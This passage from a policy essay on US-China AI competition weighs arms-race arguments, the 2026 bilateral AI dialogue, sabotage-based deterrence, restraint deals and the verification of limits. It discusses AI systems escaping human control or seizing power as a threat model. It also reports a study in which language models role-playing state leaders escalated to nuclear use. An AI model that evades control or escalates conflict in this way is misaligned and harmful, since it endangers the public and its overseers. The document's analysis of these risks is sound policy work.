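China has no equivalent of GAO to report publicly on whether the PLA tests its systems properly. Since each military wants to act faster than the other, both have a reason to reduce the time people spend checking a machine's advice. Liao expects commanders under wartime pressure to rely on such advice unless someone has clearly defined which decisions humans must make. In this respect, the PLA may be taking the same risks as the Pentagon without documenting them publicly.

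### Is it a race at all?

Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who writes about autonomous weapons, argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that the rivalry was not an arms race by the usual definition, which requires an abnormally fast build-up. Military spending on AI was far too small for that, at roughly 0.7 per cent of the American defence budget. Scharre also pointed out that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like the internal combustion engine than a missile, and that most of its uses are outside the military.

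His point about spending has weakened since then but still partly holds. The $13.4 billion request for autonomy was a little over 1 per cent of a defence request of almost a trillion dollars, and a country that had put everything into a race would spend a larger share. But defence budgets may not reflect much of the competition, because private companies pay for most AI development and the military then buys or adapts the results.

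Scharre still warned that if militaries believed they were in a race, they might cut corners on testing and deploy unsafe systems, and that faster warfare could push people out of decisions. Hegseth's strategy, written five years later, cites a race to justify accepting imperfect alignment. This supports Scharre's warning whether or not "arms race" is the right name for the competition.

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge had made a related argument in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). They thought talk of a race could do harm even if no race existed, because it could crowd out discussion of how to develop AI well and persuade others to start racing. In the stag hunt, a false report that the others have left comes true if the hunters believe it, because each of them then leaves.

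Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). By then, prominent Americans were claiming that the United States and China were racing to build superintelligence and that the winner would dominate the other. He found little evidence that China's government was in such a race, and argued that the claim was helping people in the United States to oppose regulation and international cooperation. AI Plus, which came out a few months later, supports his reading, as does the cool response to the H200, if Beijing is behind it.

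The best evidence for a race is that each side changes its behaviour because of the other. American doctrine cites adversaries' progress as a reason for more autonomy. The Pentagon's Replicator drone programme was a response to China's numerical advantage. The United States restricts chip exports to slow China down, and China has responded by trying to make its own chips. These actions cost money, so critics can't dismiss them as talk.

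There is evidence that the United States and China are racing in chips and military technology, but much less that their governments are racing to build superintelligence, especially on the Chinese side. American companies are competing to build it, and some Chinese companies say they want to, but they would have commercial reasons to do this even if their governments were friends. Beijing's position could change. If its leaders came to believe that American superintelligence was close and would leave them defenceless, they would have a motive to join a race they have mostly stayed out of. American officials who describe AI as a contest for dominance make that belief more likely.

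### The dialogue

Meanwhile, the two governments have begun to discuss AI's dangers. Their negotiators talked about AI during trade consultations in September 2026, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). When Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, the governments set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence" and the Chinese government calls it AI. Both governments promised another exchange in or by November.

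On 10 November Bessent said he also expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release. This cooperation would be easy, because better tests make both countries safer and need not reveal how to build a stronger model. Similarly, the incident channel could keep one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it would not reveal how fast either side was advancing. Judging by Fudenberg and Koh's model, a deal to slow down would need that information.

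Competition continued during the talks. The new chip rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). China's foreign and commerce ministries had objected to the rule, but the meeting went ahead. Xi called for cooperation on AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

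Bessent announced the next day that the two presidents had agreed, more specifically, that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI and that no major operation should start without a human involved. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. China's foreign ministry mentioned human control but no limits on military systems, according to *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* on the Czech site Centrum.cz. Xi had agreed with President Biden in November 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding covers far more decisions but is much vaguer.

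Neither government has explained which operations count as major or how anyone would check compliance, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out. If a commander only has to approve an operation as a whole, a drone swarm could choose its own targets once the operation had begun. The understanding might therefore rule out very little that either military wants to do. On 30 November, eleven days after the meeting, the organisers of the Autonomous Warfare Command sent out their deadlines.

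The details of the incident channel were still unsettled when the presidents met, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. By early December there was no public report of the dialogue holding a formal session. Trump and Xi were due to meet again mid-month at the G20 summit in Miami, where they had tariff cuts to complete and a trade truce to extend before it expired on 10 January.

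## Whether a state should race: seeking a lead, deterring rivals or agreeing limits

The talks between Washington and Beijing leave each government to decide how hard to compete. Strategists have proposed four approaches: racing for a lead, threatening any rival that races, agreeing that nobody will race, and giving a trailing state technology in exchange for staying out. All four start from the possibility that superintelligence could let one state dominate the rest.

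### Seeking a lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a widely read case for racing in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected superintelligence to give its owner a decisive military advantage and thought China might still build it first. He also argued that a lead would make the technology safer, because a country months ahead could use some of that time for extra work on alignment, while one only weeks ahead couldn't stop to fix a dangerous system. In his view, the United States could then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

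Time for safety research may be especially valuable late in a race, because researchers learn more from systems that resemble the dangerous ones and because very capable systems could do some of the research themselves. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) give both reasons in *Against racing to AGI*, although they oppose racing.

But racing also shortens the time between generations of AI. Suppose a new generation arrives every twelve months without a race and every six months with one. A leader that gains four months on its rival and uses them all to study one generation has ten months for it, two fewer than without a race, and only six months for each earlier generation. Racing for a lead therefore helps safety only if the lead is longer than the time lost, or if the last few months matter far more than the rest.

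Aschenbrenner doesn't show that the leader would use its lead to improve safety. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) object that he assumed Washington would make a safety regime an important goal, but that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned. A leader will slow down only if it knows how far ahead it is, fears an accident more than it wants a bigger lead, and trusts that its rival won't catch up in the meantime.

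Theft may also erase the leader's lead before the leader can use it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies' security is generally thought to reach level two or three on a five-level scale, where level five could keep out a powerful state's best spies. But a thief would still need the skill and the chips to use a stolen model.

Seeking a lead may also provoke the rival. Katzke and Futerman point to a 2024 essay in which Dario Amodei hoped that democracies would use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", leading to an "eternal 1991". The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, so officials in Beijing and Moscow could reasonably take this as a threat. Katzke and Futerman add that the United States can keep a general lead in technology without racing to superintelligence.

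*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) proposes that a leader might calm its rivals by showing that it would not use its power to crush them. The rivals would not have to trust it completely. Suppose a rival puts the loss of its independence at 100 and the expected harm to itself from a successful attack on the leader's data centres at 30. It will attack if it thinks its chance of being crushed is above 30 per cent, so lowering its estimate from 40 to 25 per cent would be enough to prevent the attack. But a state with a decisive advantage could break its promises, and its rivals know this in advance.

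### Deterring rivals by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that rivals might stop a state from dominating them through superintelligence by wrecking its project with covert sabotage, cyberattacks or, as a last resort, missiles. In their account, the expectation of such attacks would deter any state from trying. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" and model it on nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say they are describing a situation that may soon exist, not advocating attacks, though they also suggest how to make it stable.

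This kind of deterrence does not require rivals to trust each other, and it relies on abilities that states already have. It could restrain even a government that did not care about safety. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum have serious doubts about it but still think it deserves study because it could allow more time for safety work.

The threat can work only if rivals detect a bid for dominance in time. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be very hard to hide because of its data centres, energy use, supply chains and staff. But a satellite photograph of a data centre doesn't show what its chips are doing. The leading American developers sell their models to the public and can use many of the same chips to serve customers or train a more powerful system. A breakthrough in algorithms might leave no visible sign.

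Rivals also have to believe the threat. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless, especially while officials dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They think a state might still risk war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if it could see that its rival's AI systems were rapidly improving themselves.

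Cyberattacks would be a less dangerous way to stop a project, but they may not do enough damage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that few cyberattacks have had a severe effect, even in wars involving states with strong cyber forces. AI could also help defenders find and fix weaknesses. If projects became hard to hack or sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with missiles.

A leader therefore can't have both a secure lead and a stable peace. Rivals can keep pace with little effort if their spies can steal its models, but Katzke and Futerman argue that preventing this theft gives those rivals more reason to attack.

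Such attacks could escalate in several ways. A state might bomb the wrong data centre because its rival had moved the project. AI could also help an attacker hide its identity, as *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns, so the victim might retaliate against the wrong country. A state would take an attack on its data centres more seriously the more its armed forces relied on them. Hegseth's demand that the Pentagon have new commercial models within 30 days will increase that reliance, making an attack on an AI company look more like an attack on the military.

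Rendall and colleagues add that nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count planes or missiles. Two states could therefore go to war because each thought it would win.

A believable threat does not always make the other side cautious. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) simulated nuclear crises in which language models played the leaders of rival states. Two copies of Claude found each other's threats more credible than any other pair did, yet one of their games reached nuclear use on the fourth turn and ended on the seventh. A single pairing of language models is weak evidence of how governments would behave, but it is a counterexample to the idea that credible threats are enough to ensure caution.

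Even if deterrence worked, it would probably be temporary, because as chips and algorithms improve, developers will need fewer chips for the same result and may be able to spread the work over many sites. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum can't tell whether deterrence or an open race carries the higher risk of nuclear war. They see deterrence as most useful when a catastrophe or a rival's dominance is close and there is no better way to prevent it.

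### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman borrow two premises from advocates of racing. The first is that whichever state builds superintelligence first gains a decisive military advantage. The advantage would be decisive only if the technology's abilities leapt suddenly, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress, and if the system could overcome nuclear deterrence. The second is that states are rational, put their own survival first and understand what superintelligence could do.

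If both premises are true, a state that sees its rival about to succeed has reason to attack while it still can. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the leading state might avoid such an attack.

| Way to avoid an attack | Why it fails, according to Katzke and Futerman |
|---|---|
| The rival doesn't understand what superintelligence could do | Then the rival isn't racing, and the leader has no reason to race either |
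| The leader keeps its progress secret | The project is too large to hide |
| The rival expects to win the race itself | Then the race is very close, and the leader has no time to spare for safety |

A leading state that avoids war could still lose control of its AI system. If the system were powerful enough to give the state military dominance, losing control would be more dangerous, because a system able to defeat any army could also defeat the state's own army. Losing control would also be more likely, because the sudden leap needed for dominance would leave little time to develop new safeguards.

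If the leading state keeps control of its AI, whoever runs the project could use it to overpower the rest of the country. For example, an American project meant to protect democracy from China could end democracy in the United States.

Katzke and Futerman call the race a trust dilemma because of these dangers. Their example is a stag hunt in which each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*). Holding back is better whenever *p* is above 1/9, or about 11 per cent. Because this threshold is so low, they think inspections could be far from perfect and still be enough.

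Another of their examples requires much more trust. The United States thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one. If it doesn't, it thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one. It considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control (an enmity of 1), so it builds. An agreement would change this decision only if it cut the chance of a Chinese project to below 10 per cent, so the United States would have to be more than 90 per cent sure that China would not build one.

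The two examples differ because racing alone is a near-disaster in one and has a 90 per cent chance of success in the other. The remaining 10 per cent does not include the risk of war. If an American project had a 15 per cent chance of provoking an equally bad war, its total chance of disaster would be 1 − 0.85 × 0.9, or 23.5 per cent, and holding back would be better even without an agreement.

Lower enmity can have the same effect. If the risk of war is again ignored and China also has a 10 per cent chance of losing control, the United States would do better to hold back when it thinks Chinese dominance is less than about 44 per cent as bad as losing control. Which game the two states are playing depends on the size of the dangers as well as on the premises, and Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is.

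The argument about an unaware rival is also incomplete. A state might race precisely because its rival doesn't yet understand the stakes, hoping to finish before that changes. An American official could find this tempting, since Beijing has shown few signs of racing to superintelligence, but a crash programme of the size needed would probably alert Beijing.

Advocates of racing could instead claim only that superintelligence might bring dominance. This would make an attack less likely, but it would also weaken their own reason to race.

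### How strong is the case for restraint?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also grant what advocates of racing believe: that AGI is feasible soon, that it brings dominance, that national security depends on who gets it, and that a rival is racing or soon will be. They then list five catastrophic risks. AI systems with the wrong aims could seize power, or people could use obedient systems to seize it. A rival could start a preventive war. Rapid change could cause one disruption after another until society broke down, or people could gradually hand over control to machines.

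Solving alignment would remove only the danger from AI systems with the wrong aims. Reducing the other dangers also requires laws, treaties and stronger institutions. This is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner's plan, because a few months might be enough to fix a model but not to negotiate a treaty or pass and enforce new laws.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that winning would bring dominance. A small lead might not be enough, and theft, copying and sabotage would make a large lead hard to gain. They express the argument as changes to a state's payoffs, of which only the order matters.

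| Outcome for a state | As advocates of racing see it | With the dangers of a race | With doubts about dominance as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Holds back, as the rival does | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Races, as the rival does | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Holds back alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two columns of payoffs describe a prisoner's dilemma. In the last column, a state gains nothing by racing if its rival holds back, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This is true only of strict dominance. Racing is still never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races, so a state with any doubt that its rival will hold back would race.

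Their own arguments support a larger change to the payoffs. To account for accidents, they lower the payoff for racing only when both sides race, but a state that races alone also has less time for safety. If racing alone were worth 2 instead of 3, the game would be a stag hunt.

Much of their case depends on the claim that a state can influence its rival. They don't say what a state should do if it were certain its rival would race regardless. They argue that no government can be certain of this, and that racing makes a rival more likely to race.

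Rendall and colleagues combine these arguments into three risks for the United States: China could win the race, the race could cause a war, or AI could escape human control. Unlike the other two risks, losing control of AI harms the winner along with everyone else. In their view, this gives even a state with a good chance of winning a reason to avoid the race.

### Trading technology for restraint

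Katzke and Futerman's agreement would require both sides to stop. *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft by Stafford and Trager (2022), models a deal in which only the follower stops and the leader gives it technology in return.

In the model, two states accumulate knowledge one discovery at a time. In each period, a state can give up 1 unit of payoff to do research. Research may produce a discovery, but it may also cause an accident that harms both states. Each discovery by the more advanced state has a fixed chance of being transformative AI, which ends the race and gives the winner a lasting benefit and the loser a lasting loss. Ordinary discoveries are also valuable, especially to a state whose rival lacks them.

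Under the deal, the follower does no research. Each time the leader discovers something, it gives the follower one of its older discoveries, so the gap stays the same. If either side breaks the deal, both go back to competing permanently. The leader is certain to reach transformative AI first, and the follower gets a steady supply of technology without having to develop it. Accidents are also less common, because only the leader experiments and it shares only what it has already tested.

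Sometimes the deal works only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, an ordinary discovery is worth 0.9 a period to a state that has it alone, or 0.45 to each state if two share it. Transformative AI is worth 1 a period to the winner and −4 to the loser.

| Gap, in discoveries | Follower | Leader | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prefers to race, because it could win | Would share | Race |
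| 2 | Would stop | Would share | Deal |
| 3 or more | Would stop | Prefers to keep its discoveries, because it is unlikely to lose | Race |

If the harm from losing is only 1 per period, no gap between leader and follower makes a deal possible, because the leader has too little to fear from a race. Higher stakes can therefore make a deal easier. When ordinary discoveries are worth little, a distant follower gives up without being paid, so no gap is too large to avoid a race. A race happens at any gap if those discoveries are worth a great deal.

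The deal is partly self-enforcing, because the follower stays close enough to return to the race. If the leader instead pays the follower cash to do no research, the leader pulls further ahead until it no longer needs to pay. A follower that foresees this may refuse the money and race from the start.

Stafford and Trager also model a version of the deal without inspections, in which the leader can't see whether the follower is doing secret research. The follower can't openly use what it finds, and an accident would expose the research. Cheating isn't worthwhile if transformative AI is probably a long way off, or if accidents are likely or damaging, because the follower gets the leader's older discoveries anyway.

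In another version, the follower can't see what the leader has discovered, so the leader hands over one discovery at a time on a fixed schedule. This can also work, though the deal may collapse if bad luck leaves the leader with nothing to share. In both versions, only one state is unable to see the other's work, so neither shows that a deal could survive if both states hid their work.

Stafford and Trager compare the deal to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. By the end of 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to ban the spread of nuclear weapons. Countries without the weapons objected to being permanently divided from those that had them. By June 1968 the treaty also promised them access to civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them.

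Some studies have found that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek nuclear weapons, although one of them found that joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty made a weapons programme less likely. Civilian and military AI are probably even harder to separate than civilian and military nuclear technology, so sharing AI technology could bring a lagging state closer to the system it had promised not to build.

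In the model, the follower also accepts certain defeat. This makes sense if it would almost surely lose anyway and could tolerate the result. A state that expected defeat to end its independence might attack instead, but the model leaves out war and sabotage. The leader would need to offer technology before it won and, as *Demonstrating Restraint* suggests, some protection afterwards.

American sales of H200 chips to China resemble one side of this bargain, but in return the United States asks for a share of the revenue rather than restraint in AI development.

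### What verification would need

An agreement to stop or slow AI development needs a limit that both sides can recognise. Katzke and Futerman draw on research by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who find that arms control works best when inspectors can tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones and when the technology isn't spread throughout the economy and the armed forces. AI in general meets neither condition. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence would meet both, because nobody depends on it yet and only the largest projects could produce it. But developers may reach it by improving ordinary commercial models, in which case the early stages of a forbidden project would look like normal business.

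Inspectors would have to find the large data centres and then learn what the chips inside were doing. Satellites can help find the data centres. To check the chips, Katzke and Futerman suggest combining outside auditors, whistleblowers and controls built into the chips. Any one of these methods could miss a violation, but a state that cheated would have to evade all of them.

States would also need to protect their secrets. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance often reveal too much about a country's defences. Katzke and Futerman propose keeping military AI in different data centres from the large training clusters that inspectors would visit. Anthropic's arrangement with METR similarly keeps the architecture of Anthropic's models hidden.

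The less time cheating takes, the more reliable inspections must be. Suppose inspectors have a 70 per cent chance of catching a secret project in any given year. They would catch a three-year project 97 per cent of the time, but a three-month project only 26 per cent. An agreement that lets both sides come close to superintelligence would therefore need much faster inspections than one that stops them while they are still years away.

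The limit would also have to fall as technology improved. If a forbidden system takes 100,000 chips to train today and the number halves every year, it will take 12,500 in three years and about 780 in seven. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware. Limits on large data centres would then no longer be enough.

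Inspections can reveal cheating but not punish it. Katzke and Futerman think the fear of restarting a race may be enough to deter cheating if governments understand the danger. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think enforcement would have to be very strong, and they find few concrete proposals beyond severe economic sanctions. Sanctions would probably not deter a state that expected to dominate the world before they took effect, so inspectors would have to catch violations well before a state reached that position.

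States can share safety research without inspectors. Rendall and colleagues argue that no state wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share whatever it learns about alignment. But a rival with somewhat safer systems might deploy them sooner, a danger known as risk compensation.
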